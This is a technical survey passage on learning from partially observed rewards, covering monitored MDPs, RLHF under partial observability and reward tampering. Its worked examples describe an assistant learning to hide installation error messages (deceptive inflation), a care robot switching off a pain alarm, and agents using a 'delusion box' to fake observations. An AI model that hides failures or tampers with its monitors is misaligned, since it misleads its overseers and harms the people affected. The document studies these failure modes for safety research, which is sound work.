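The cube root in Kosoy's bound comes from the penalty for observing the reward. The simplest example is a problem without states. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options and sees the reward only if it accepts a fixed penalty c. Suppose two options differ in average reward by Δ. Telling them apart takes roughly 1/Δ² observations, for a total penalty of c/Δ². Choosing the worse one for all n rounds loses nΔ. The worst case is when these two losses are equal, at Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), where the loss is about c^(1/3) · n^(2/3).

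When the agent can see rewards without giving anything up, it loses only Δ each time it tries the worse option. It therefore loses about 1/Δ in total while telling the options apart, and its worst-case loss is about n^(1/2). Over a million rounds with c = 1, the loss is on the order of 10,000 at the n^(2/3) rate and 1,000 at the n^(1/2) rate. According to *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), the n^(2/3) rate applies more generally when the agent can get the information it needs but may have to give up a constant amount of reward in each round to get it.

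The usual exploration methods cannot determine when an agent should give up some reward, c, to see what an action earned. An optimistic agent, for example, tries actions that might be very good. But looking always leaves the agent worse off by c than taking the same action without looking, so optimism never favours looking. A greedy calculation of the value of information also fails, because one more observation seldom changes which action appears best. The agent has to value a series of observations together. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb in which the agent estimates how many observations in a row it would take to change which action appears best, and looks only if the total reward given up is below some multiple of the loss expected from committing now.

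They also point out that some rewards are not worth measuring. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so learning the value of that position cannot improve anyone's play. Similarly, an agent gains nothing from measuring pain that all of its available actions would cause equally, although the people responsible for the agent might want to know about it.

In these problems the agent stops observing once it knows the average rewards well enough. A person's hidden state keeps changing, so the agent may need to keep measuring it indefinitely. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) model a health app that sends users encouragement and can also send them surveys. A survey carries no immediate penalty, but too many may make the user less engaged later. They prove that an agent can learn any such problem with finitely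 many states from a polynomial number of samples, whereas POMDPs in general may need exponentially many. The proof assumes that the survey reveals the user's true state, which would not hold if tired users answered at random.

### A monitor between the agent and the reward

An agent often cannot observe its reward on request. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors. When the owner is out, nobody scolds the robot for spilling water, but the spill is just as bad. To get feedback, the robot may need to wait for the owner, move to a room with sensors or turn a sensor on.

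A monitored MDP represents unseen rewards with two linked decision processes. The environment has states, actions and rewards. The monitor has its own states and actions, such as whether the owner is at home and whether the robot asks for feedback, and may have its own rewards, such as a penalty for asking. A monitor function takes the true environment reward and the monitor's state and action, and returns either a number or ⊥, which means "no reward observed". The agent tries to maximize the sum of the environment and monitor rewards, including the ones it never sees. Unlike in a POMDP, the agent sees the state. The two models could be combined, which would be necessary if the human's state were hidden.

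An agent that treats a missing reward (⊥) as zero can overestimate the total reward of its actions. In one of the paper's examples, the two legs of a round trip between places A and B give rewards of −10 and 2, while the legs of a round trip between B and C give −1 and 1. Such an agent requests feedback only on the leg that gives 2. It then estimates the total for a round trip between A and B as 2, when the true total is −8, which is worse than the total of 0 for a round trip between B and C.

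The paper tests several ways of handling ⊥ on a grid of nine cells. Reaching the goal earns 1, entering certain cells carries a penalty of 10, and feedback carries a penalty of 0.2 per step. Agents that treated ⊥ as zero walked through the penalty cells with monitoring off. Agents that discarded every step without feedback learned to ask for it constantly, and they moved at random when the monitor was off and they received none. Another method estimated the environment and monitoring rewards separately and added the estimates. In the version where the agent had to press a button to switch monitoring on or off, an agent using this method got stuck against a wall because the two estimates were highest for different directions. Only one method found the best policy in all three versions of the task. It learned a model of the environment reward from the steps with feedback and used that model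 to fill in the missing rewards.

Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds an optimal policy, given unlimited exploration, under three conditions. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out traps. For every action in every state, there must be some circumstances in which the agent can observe the reward. The monitor must also be truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or nothing.

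Exploring enough is difficult in practice. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the start, a large coin at the far end and a button that reveals the coins' values but carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and keeps taking the nearer one. It never presses the button, so it never learns that the far coin is worth more. The paper's method, Directed-E², avoids this by regularly sending the agent to the state-action pair it has tried least.

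### Assuming the worst about what nobody sees

If the monitor never shows some rewards, the agent cannot distinguish between problems that have the same states, actions, transitions and monitor but differ in those hidden rewards. The agent's problem is solvable if at least one policy is optimal in all of them. Otherwise, no amount of experience can guarantee an optimal policy. In the extreme case, which the literature calls hopeless, the agent never sees any environment reward.

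For unsolvable problems, Parisi and colleagues propose a minimax objective:

π↓ = arg max_π min_{M′ ∈ [M]} V(π, M′)

Here [M] is the set of problems the agent cannot tell apart from the real one, and V(π, M′) is the expected return of policy π in problem M′. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case return across these problems. In practice, it assigns the lowest possible value to every reward it can never see.

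*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that can go right, up or left. It learns that right leads to a snake and up leads to gold bars. Left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts, it assumes that left leads to a snake and takes the gold, even if left leads to the chest.

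The algorithm has three parts. It starts from exploration bonuses, which add an amount proportional to 1/√N to each estimate, where N is the number of observations behind it. The agent therefore favors whatever it has observed least. If it can never see the reward for an action, N stays at zero and the bonus never shrinks, so the agent would keep returning to that action forever.

The algorithm prevents this by pessimistically assuming that a reward has the lowest possible value until the agent has seen it at least once. That alone would discourage the agent from trying actions whose rewards are visible only occasionally, so the third part forces it to spend some episodes trying to observe rewards it has not yet seen. In these episodes, the agent favours actions whose rewards might still become visible. After N failed attempts to see a reward, it puts the chance of seeing it at no more than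 1 − e^(−β/N), where β sets the confidence level. With β = 3, for example, 100 failures lower this limit to about 3%. The share of episodes devoted to observation falls over time.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value on all but roughly

|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward. If feedback becomes half as likely, the bound doubles, and the authors show for a simpler problem that no algorithm can essentially improve on this dependence. The bound is far too large to use as a training budget. With γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)⁻⁵ alone is 10 billion. In their experiments the authors tuned the algorithm's settings by hand.

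It still learned faster than Directed-E² in 43 of 48 small benchmark tasks and performed about equally in the other five. In a separate task with some permanently hidden rewards, it found the minimax policy even when the monitor showed the remaining rewards only 5% of the time. Giving it a correct model of that monitor in advance cut the steps it needed by about 30%. Directed-E² kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards, partly because it began with random guesses about them. The paper acknowledges that Directed-E² would eventually converge too if its initial guesses were pessimistic.

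### What pessimism costs

The hidden rewards in that last task were all −10, the lowest possible value, so pessimism was correct and the experiment could not measure how much reward pessimism loses when it is wrong. The snake and chest example gives some idea. If a snake is worth −10, gold 0.1 and treasure 1, as in the paper's test task, an agent that maximized expected reward would go left once it was more than about 92% sure of finding the chest, while a minimax agent would not go left even if it were 99.9% sure.

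Pessimism also does not make an agent careful in places where it gets no feedback. In a ward without sensors, the robot never learns the value of lifting a patient or of leaving the patient on the floor, so it assumes both have the lowest possible value. It therefore avoids the ward if it can. If it cannot, pessimism gives it no reason to prefer one action to another.

To learn which rewards are hidden, the agent has to try an action many times before it can conclude that feedback will not come, and each attempt may hurt someone. The theorem limits the number of steps on which the policy is poor, but not the harm done on those steps. The benchmark tasks also restart after every episode, so they do not model lasting harm such as an injury to a patient.

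An agent could avoid some of these drawbacks by inferring hidden rewards from similar cases. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) trains a neural network to predict rewards for a simulated plant-watering robot that gets feedback only in the left half of a room. This problem is unsolvable by the formal definition because the rewards in the right half could be anything, and a minimax agent would stay out of that half. The trained robot watered plants in both halves and earned almost the same reward in each, because the plants look the same throughout the room.

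Cacti were then added to the right half only. The robot lost 1 point each time it watered a cactus, but it never saw this penalty. Although the cacti looked different, it watered them about as often as the other plants. Similarly, a robot that had learned from talkative patients might treat silent patients the same way it treats talkative ones.

To make the robot more cautious, 500 reward models were trained from different random starting points. Training then repeatedly sampled 10 of these and improved the policy according to the most pessimistic one. In a new test with unfamiliar plants in the right half, the ordinary robot watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often, and it watered familiar plants 16% to 29% more often than the ordinary robot did. This test was easier than the previous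 one in an important way, because the monitored half also contained cacti, so the models were trained on examples of watering doing harm. The method also depends on disagreement among the models. If all 500 make the same mistake about an unfamiliar plant or patient, the method won't make the robot cautious.

### Truthful reports and missing reports

Parisi and colleagues' convergence proof and the guarantee for the minimax algorithm both assume a truthful monitor, so the supervisor can sometimes be away but never mistaken. If the monitor in the example with places A, B and C reported every reward below −1 as −1 and every reward above 1 as 1, the agent would conclude that the two round trips were equally good. An evaluator who approves of a silent lift that hurt the patient is also not truthful in this sense, and learning from such judgements needs a separate theory.

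Even a truthful monitor can mislead the agent if the chance that it reports a reward depends on the reward's value. Parisi and colleagues' method estimates each reward by averaging the reports it has received. This works if the reward for a given state and action never varies, or if reports go missing at random. But their definition of a monitor also allows the chance of a report to depend on the reward.

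In the care robot example with no alarm, one patient in ten is in pain, and lifting is worth −1.1 on average. Suppose every comfortable patient reports how the lift went, but only a quarter of those in pain do. The reports are all true, but their average is (0.9 × 1 − 0.025 × 20) / 0.925, or +0.43, so the robot learns to lift everyone. More reports of the same kind would make it more confident in this wrong answer.

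This difficulty remains under Kosoy's theorem, which guarantees an unbiased estimate only of the reward that the designer's experiment defines. If the experiment is to ask patients whether they are in pain, the reward depends on what they would answer. Some patients may play down their pain to avoid being a nuisance, and a robot that estimates this reward accurately would then learn how to get them to say they are fine, even if they are still in pain.

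## What theory says about feedback from people with partial views

Unlike patients who play down pain they can feel, evaluators who watch a recording may report honestly on something they cannot see. To work out how useful these evaluators' judgements are, theorists start with an evaluator who sees everything.

Suppose this evaluator compares many pairs of events according to the choice formula given earlier. For a given β, each preference probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so enough comparisons determine the return function up to a constant added to all courses of events. This constant changes every policy's expected return equally, so it does not affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Joar Skalse and others and study how it changes when the evaluator sees only part of the events.

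### Learning how good events look

Let s be a complete sequence of states and o the sequence of observations that the evaluator gets. The matrix B has a row for each possible o and a column for each possible s, and its entry B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to s after seeing o. Multiplying B by the true returns G gives the return the evaluator expects:

(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

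These beliefs can be any probabilities that add up to 1 in each row, and they need not be accurate. Ordinary RLHF ignores them. If each s always produces the same observations O(s), then even unlimited comparisons lead to the wrong return function:

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

Training then maximizes J_obs(π), the average of G_obs under policy π, instead of J(π), the average of the true return. The policy is therefore optimized for how good events look to the evaluator rather than how good they are. Direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same flaw.

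The two averages would be equal if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects. If the evaluator knew that the care robot could sense pain and lifted only comfortable patients, they would infer from any lift that the patient was comfortable. They would judge the same recording less favorably if they knew that the robot lifted every silent patient. Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic, and in the rest of their analysis B stays the same whatever policy the agent follows.

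Evaluators also cannot always solve the problem by choosing differently. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has three options, a, b and c, and no pattern of preferences leads it to pick c, the best one. Option c usually looks identical to b but occasionally turns out like a. If the evaluator prefers the look of b and c, the agent picks b, which produces that look every time. If the evaluator prefers the look of a, the agent picks a.

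### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each sequence of states:

overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max{0, G_obs(s) − G(s)}

underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max{0, G(s) − G_obs(s)}

Averaging the overestimation and underestimation errors over the sequences that a policy produces gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but is actually worse. Overjustification is a problem even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

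The care robot can show both failures at once if it senses pain perfectly but its evaluator hears only the alarm and has the beliefs calculated earlier.

| | Lift every comfortable patient | Lift every silent patient |
|---|---|---|
| True value, J | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| How good it looks, J_obs | −0.40 | 0.41 |
| Average overestimation error | 0 | 0.41 |
| Average underestimation error | 1.30 | 0.41 |

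The first policy is the best one, but it lifts patients during false alarms, and the evaluator thinks those lifts probably hurt them. RLHF therefore produces the second policy. Compared with the first, it shows deceptive inflation because some of its silent lifts hurt patients but still look good. It also shows overjustification because it doesn't lift comfortable patients when doing so would look harmful.

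The paper's main theorem states that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal and the truly optimal policy does not maximize J_obs. The proof is short. For any sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, so for any policy

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the best policy but is worse, so both sides are larger for it. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher, its underestimation error lower, or both. In the table, the difference rises from −1.30 to 0.

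The definition of "deceptive" requires less than the word suggests. The agent doesn't have to intend anything, nor does the evaluator have to be too optimistic overall. In the second column, the evaluator misjudges every silent lift, but the errors cancel, so the average estimate is exactly right. A policy can also be worse than it looks and still be the best one available. The theorem does not quantify how much reward the failures lose.

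### Hidden error messages

The paper's main example is an assistant that installs software. It first installs a graphics card's drivers, which is worth 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit for the card. Success is worth another 10 and failure −5. The assistant can also discard any error messages, which makes a failure worth −5 − r, where r is the user's dislike of hidden failures. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log does not mention CUDA, the assistant either stopped after the drivers or failed to install CUDA and hid the error. In the table, r is 1 and "suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure after seeing such a log.

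| | Stop after drivers | Try CUDA, log errors | Try CUDA, hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success: true value | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| The same, as it looks with 50% suspicion | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% chance of success: true value | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| The same, as it looks with 90% suspicion | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy is to try the installation and log any errors, but RLHF teaches the assistant to hide them, which is called deceptive inflation. A failed installation has a return of −4 if the errors are logged and −5 if they are hidden. But when the errors are hidden, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant merely stopped, and so values the log at −2. Hiding errors looks better than logging them whenever the evaluator's estimated probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding errors. Here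 r is 1, so the threshold is 83%.

In the second case the installation will probably fail, so the assistant should stop. But the suspicious evaluator would interpret stopping as a hidden failure. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant overjustification: it attempts the installation with full logging, at a true loss of 3.5, because the evaluator can then see from the log that it hid nothing. Lowering the suspicion below 83% would only make the assistant hide errors again, so no level of suspicion leads to the right policy. Hiding always looks better than stopping because it produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

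Trust has a similar effect in a second example, where the assistant should install the NumPy library with logging that reports only errors. An empty log then means that the installation succeeded or that the assistant never attempted it. Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success and the penalty for an unwanted long log is 1. If the evaluator sees an empty log and believes the chance that the installation succeeded is above 30%, the assistant learns not to install NumPy. If the evaluator is less trusting, it learns to produce the long log.

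### Working backwards from the evaluator's beliefs

If the designer knew B, a program could search for return functions that would lead someone with those beliefs to make the recorded choices. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function fits all the choices exactly when it equals G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ belongs to

ker B ∩ im Γ

The kernel of B, ker B, contains the changes to returns that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observed. The matrix Γ sums the rewards of individual states into returns, and its image, im Γ, contains all the returns it can produce. The ambiguity is the intersection of ker B and im Γ, and no amount of comparison data can reduce it.

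When the care robot lifts silent patients, the evaluator's choices determine only the average reward under the evaluator's beliefs, which is 0.49. Rewards of −20 for lifting a silent patient in pain and 1 for lifting a silent comfortable one give this average, but so do rewards of 20 and 0.01. A robot that sensed pain and learned the second pair would be rewarded most for hurting silent patients who are in pain.

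This ambiguity disappears if being lifted in pain is a single state, whatever the alarm did beforehand. It then has a single reward, x, and being lifted in comfort has a single reward, y. If nothing else carries a reward, the evaluator's judgements of lifts after an alarm and after silence give two equations:

0.47x + 0.53y = −8.9

0.024x + 0.976y = 0.49

Apart from rounding, the only solution is x = −20 and y = 1. A robot that senses pain and learns these rewards will lift exactly the comfortable patients and earn the full 0.9. This works even if the evaluator's beliefs are false, as long as the designer knows what they are. On the ward of quiet sufferers, an evaluator might still think that a silent patient has only a 2.4% chance of being in pain, and a designer who knew the evaluator believed this would recover the right rewards.

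In the CUDA example the ambiguity remains, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits the evaluator's choices just as well as a reward of 0 for success with error logging and 20 for success without it. An assistant that learned the second pair of rewards would hide errors even though the designer had modelled the evaluator correctly. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because only one log has two possible explanations and the other logs determine the return of one of them, which fixes the return of the other.

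Timing can also help. In another example, two hidden states look the same, but the evaluator expects them in different proportions depending on the delay before a recognizable event. Short and long delays give two different equations, enough to solve for both rewards.

### Small errors in the assumed beliefs

Nobody knows B exactly. When the ambiguity is zero, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error of size ρ in the assumed beliefs leads to a limited error in the inferred returns:

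‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

G̃ is the inferred return function, and Q depends on how well the evaluator's beliefs distinguish between the possible return functions. The bound also limits the regret of the resulting policy.

The size of Q matters in practice. If the care robot's designer assumed that the evaluator's belief in pain after silence was 5% instead of 2.4%, the inferred rewards would be about −20.7 and 1.6, which is close to the truth. But suppose the alarm were almost useless, and the evaluator put the chance of pain at 10.5% after an alarm and 9.5% after silence. If the designer assumed 10% instead of 9.5%, the inferred rewards would be about −38.8 and 3.2. The designer therefore has to know the evaluator's beliefs more precisely when observations change those beliefs less.

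The paper tests the idea on the two software examples with a simulated evaluator. A program learned rewards from the evaluator's exact choice probabilities, once by ordinary RLHF and once with the correct B built in, and then computed the best policy for those rewards. Ordinary RLHF gave a suboptimal policy in all four cases, while modelling the evaluator's view gave the optimal policy in three. Modelling failed in the CUDA case with a 50% chance of success, where the assistant still hid its errors. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the other CUDA case to luck, because the theory predicts ambiguity there too. The theory therefore explains two of the successes, both in the NumPy example and both with the evaluator's beliefs known perfectly. The paper also constructs a case in which modelling the evaluator can do worse than simply maximizing J_obs, because some return functions that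 fit the feedback lead to worse policies.

### Beliefs about features

A real evaluator does not assign a probability to every possible sequence of states. Nor is a missing view the only source of error, since language models have also misled people who saw a whole answer but lacked the time or skill to check it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace the matrix of probabilities with beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security hole. The true return of a course of events ξ is

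G(ξ) = Σ λ_ω(ξ) R(ω)

where the sum runs over the features ω, λ_ω(ξ) is how strongly a feature is really present, and R(ω) is how much the person likes it. The evaluator's rating of an observation o uses the same R but replaces λ_ω(ξ) with ε_ω(o), which is how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. A human belief model consists of the set of features, the functions λ and ε, and any restrictions on R that the designer knows in advance. The main analysis assumes that evaluators can give numerical ratings, and an appendix deals with comparisons.

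A belief model is complete if the ratings leave no ambiguity about the true returns. This is guaranteed if the true features of every possible course of events are weighted sums, with positive or negative weights, of the evaluator's beliefs about the observations. In one example, a child, Alice, cares about four features of stories: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of four suitably varied stories, −3, 1, 0 and 4, are enough to calculate that she values these features at −2, 2, 1 and −1. Three stories would be enough if the designer knew in advance that her values for scariness and moral lessons were equal and opposite.

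In another example, more directly about harm, an evaluator rates four blocks of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Because the evaluator believes that none of the blocks has a hole, the ratings contain no information about how much the evaluator dislikes security holes. A reward function that gives the agent positive reward for creating them fits the ratings perfectly. Adding a fifth block with a hole that the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first hole.

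This is encouraging for rare or subtle harms, because evaluators do not have to catch every instance. But the designer has to know that the evaluator missed the security hole in one block and saw it in the other. A designer who wrongly assumed the evaluator had noticed both would interpret the high rating of the first block as tolerance of security holes.

### A model that covers the evaluator's

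Designers cannot list the features that an evaluator uses, let alone the evaluator's beliefs about each one. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model can replace the evaluator's. One belief model covers another if, for every reward function that the second allows, the first allows one with the same true returns and the same ratings. If a model is complete and covers the evaluator's, any reward function in it that reproduces the ratings gives the correct returns, so the designer does not need to know the evaluator's own model.

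These two requirements partly conflict. A richer model is more likely to cover the evaluator's, but it has at least as much ambiguity. In the paper's example, a hand moves around a grid of four squares and should press a button. The evaluator sees the grid from below and cannot tell whether the hand is in the upper or lower row. If rewards may differ between mirror-image positions, a bonus in one position can cancel a penalty in the other, and the designer cannot detect either from the ratings. If the designer requires mirror-image positions to have the same reward, the model still covers the evaluator's and the ambiguity disappears.

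Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. One would supply the features of the actual events, and an adapted version would supply the evaluator's beliefs. Covering holds if a single linear map translates the network's features into the evaluator's, both for what happened and for what the evaluator believes happened. Research on sparse autoencoders gives some reason to hope that such a map exists. Sparse autoencoders linearly map a language model's internal activity to a large number of features, many of which people can interpret.

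Lang and Forré did not test the proposal, which requires more than a network with the right concepts. A network may represent pain very well and still be poor at predicting when a particular nurse would overlook it. The pointers problem also applies here, because what a person cares about may not correspond to anything in the network. And since foundation models have many features, the designer might need many ratings, or strong restrictions on the rewards, to make the model complete.

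### Asking the agent what happened

A designer could try to improve the evaluator's beliefs instead of modelling them. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few hard-to-get judgements based on full observation with many easy-to-get ones based on partial views. They also suggest letting the evaluator question the agent. If the care robot's sensor detects pain during a silent lift, and the robot reports it when asked, the evaluator can judge the lift almost as if the pain were visible.

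This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in 2021. This approach is attractive because nobody has to specify B. Instead, the designer has to find out what the agent believes and translate it from the agent's internal concepts into ones a person understands. Lang and colleagues described this as unsolved in 2024.

Rewarding the agent for answers that the evaluator finds convincing would not be enough. After a silent lift, the evaluator already puts the chance that the patient was comfortable at 97.6%, so "no pain" would earn a good rating whether or not it was true. The answers would then have the same blind spot as the ratings they were supposed to improve. A nurse could check some answers by examining patients, but the agent might learn to be accurate only in the kinds of cases that nurses check. The mathematical model in *When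 Your AIs Deceive You* does not cover these conversations, because what the evaluator observes in it depends only on the state of the environment and not directly on what the agent does or says.

### When the person's own state changes

Both theories treat the evaluator's values and ways of forming beliefs as fixed. But someone reading a chatbot's reply may become frustrated halfway through and judge the rest more harshly. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) includes this changing internal state in the reward. At step h, the agent sees a state s_h and takes an action a_h. The person has an internal state u_h, whose probabilities depend on everything that has happened so far, including earlier internal states. The reward is r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h). The agent sees neither u_h nor the reward, but gets feedback at p of the H steps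 in each episode.

The feedback can be cardinal or duelling. With cardinal feedback, the person judges a single interaction, for example with a thumbs-up, and the probability of that verdict depends on the reward. With duelling feedback, the person compares two interactions, and the answer depends on the difference between their rewards.

An agent that ignores the history can do badly no matter how long it trains. In the paper's example, two visible situations occur at random. The person is satisfied only if the agent takes one action until the second situation first appears and the other action from then on. An agent that remembers whether the second situation has appeared can satisfy the person every time, but one that considers only the present situation and the time step does so in at most three quarters of episodes. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

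The obvious remedy is to treat the whole history as the state, but there are far too many histories. With 10 visible states, 5 actions and 20 steps, there are about 10³⁴. Kausik and colleagues avoid part of this problem by learning the visible transitions separately, since these depend only on the present state and action. With S visible states and A actions, the regret of their algorithm POR-UCRL after T episodes is, with high probability and ignoring logarithms, at most about

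(p S √(HA) + Σₕ √(d_E,h · d_C,h)) · √T

The sum runs over the steps with feedback. The two d terms measure how hard it is to learn the reward at step h. The first, d_E,h, reflects how long new histories can continue to produce results the agent did not predict, and the second, d_C,h, reflects the number of reward functions it must consider. Since regret grows with √T, the average loss per episode approaches zero as T grows.

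The second part of the bound can still be very large. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock that has H digits and A options for each. The lock clicks after each correct digit if all the previous digits were also correct, but the click is sometimes too faint to hear. If the agent gets feedback only at the end, every algorithm has a regret of at least about √(A^H · T), and A^H is a million for six digits with ten options each. With feedback at every step, the existing algorithm GOLF can learn one digit at a time, and the measure of difficulty in its bound falls from about A^H to A. POR-UCRL cannot use this structure because it learns the rewards for each step separately.

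If distress builds up through a particular series of actions, the agent may learn far more by asking the person along the way than by asking once at the end. But frequent questions may have drawbacks; a health app's surveys, for example, can make users less engaged.

Comparisons raise a further problem, because the person experiences both options. Kausik and colleagues define duelling regret as the average shortfall of the two policies. If an algorithm for cardinal feedback treats the outcome of the comparison as its reward, it maximizes that reward by pairing the best policy with the worst, so the person keeps getting one terrible option and the regret grows in proportion to T. Kausik and colleagues instead choose both policies from those that could still be optimal given the data so far, and run the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. This gives a regret bound of the same order as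 the one for cardinal feedback. The bound limits the total loss but does not prevent bad options early on, when almost any policy could still be optimal.

### What each theory takes as known

The three papers make different assumptions about the person who gives the feedback.

| | Lang and colleagues, with B modelled | Lang and Forré | Kausik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the difficulty | The person does not see everything | The person does not see or understand everything | The person's internal state changes |
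| What the feedback depends on | The return the person expects | The features the person believes are present | The actual reward |
| What the designer must know | The person's probabilities for every observation | A complete model that covers the person's features and beliefs | Sets of functions that contain the true ones for rewards, internal states and transitions |

Of the three theories, the framework of Kausik and colleagues requires the designer to know the fewest specifics about the person, since the agent learns how internal states arise and affect the reward. But it assumes that the person's feedback reflects the actual reward, apart from random noise. That assumption is reasonable when the reward is the person's own satisfaction with a conversation, but not when someone else judges a recording or when a user is happy with advice that will turn out to be harmful. The other two theories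 allow for such mistakes but require the designer to know or model them. None of the three covers a nurse rating recordings at the end of a long shift who misses some of the pain and also becomes less patient as the night goes on.

The general model of Kausik and colleagues allows internal states to be random, but their regret bounds also assume that each internal state is a fixed, though unknown, function of the visible history. This assumption excludes the patients who are hardest for the care robot to protect, because if two patients have the same visible history and only one is in pain, no function of that history can be right about both.

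## Incentives to change what is observed

In deceptive inflation, an assistant may hide an error message instead of avoiding the error. The care robot could similarly switch off the pain alarm. Whether this raises its reward depends on how the designer calculates it.

| | Alarm on | Alarm off |
|---|---|---|
| Reward read from the alarm | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| True value of the resulting behaviour | 0.41 | −1.1 |
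| Belief-based reward | 0.41 | 0 |
| True value of the resulting behaviour | 0.41 | 0 |

If the reward comes from the alarm, the robot can switch the alarm off and earn +1 for every patient it lifts, but it then hurts 10 patients in 100 visits instead of 2. With a belief-based reward, the robot's best option after switching off the alarm would be to stop every time, at a loss of 0.41 per visit. It therefore leaves the alarm on.

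This protection lasts only while a reading can change what the robot does. If the penalty were so high that the robot never lifted anyone, the robot would have no reason to keep the alarm working, even if nurses relied on it.

The robot also has to account for what switching off the alarm does. Suppose one part of its software correctly predicts that a disabled alarm will stay silent, while another still interprets silence as if the alarm worked. The robot then expects +0.49 from every visit, more than the 0.41 it gets with the alarm on, so it disables the alarm. Exact Bayesian reasoning rules out this inconsistency, but a learned system could have it.

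### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study a general version of this problem. They imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. Part of each action affects the world, and the rest is a program that rewrites the agent's next observation. They ask which idealized agents, with unlimited computing power, would use the box.

An agent that receives its reward as part of its observations would program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It does not have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it would get in a world with a box if it didn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore prefers the box once

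P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

With an average reward of 0.83, this threshold is about 85%, and exploring the world can make the agent that confident.

Agents with other aims would use the box too. An agent that has to reach a goal would fake the observations that indicate success if this were quicker than reaching the goal. An agent that earns reward for correct predictions would feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a lasting reason to leave its observations alone, because fabricated observations teach it nothing about the world. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them. They also argue, for a simplified case in which the environment can overwrite the agent's code, that the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive.

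The gain from tampering can also be small. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) calculates optimal policies for gridworlds with a homeostatic reward, which depends on keeping an internal variable near a target. In the two settings where tampering carried no penalty and the paper reports these figures, the optimal agent tampered once or twice and still reached its goal. Tampering added 0.012 to its return in one setting and 0.048 in the other, and a penalty above 0.035 per act of tampering prevented it in both. These calculations assume that the agent sees the whole grid.

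### Computing utility from a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that agents compute utility from a model of the world instead of directly from their observations. The agent first learns a model q from its history of actions and observations, h. Its utility is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where the sum runs over z, the possible histories of the model's hidden variables. This is a belief-based reward in which the agent has to learn the model for itself.

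In one of the paper's examples, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 for each correct prediction. If it watches the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it can only guess, and the average falls to 0.5. Hibbard proves a similar result for a variable that the agent must infer from two others. In a fully predictable world, however, an agent with an accurate model would not need to observe anything further, so it would have no reason to protect its sensors.

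The designer has to define the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests specifying conditions, such as a particular person being healthy, that the agent would match to variables in its model. He assumes that algorithms for this matching exist, so the pointers problem remains.

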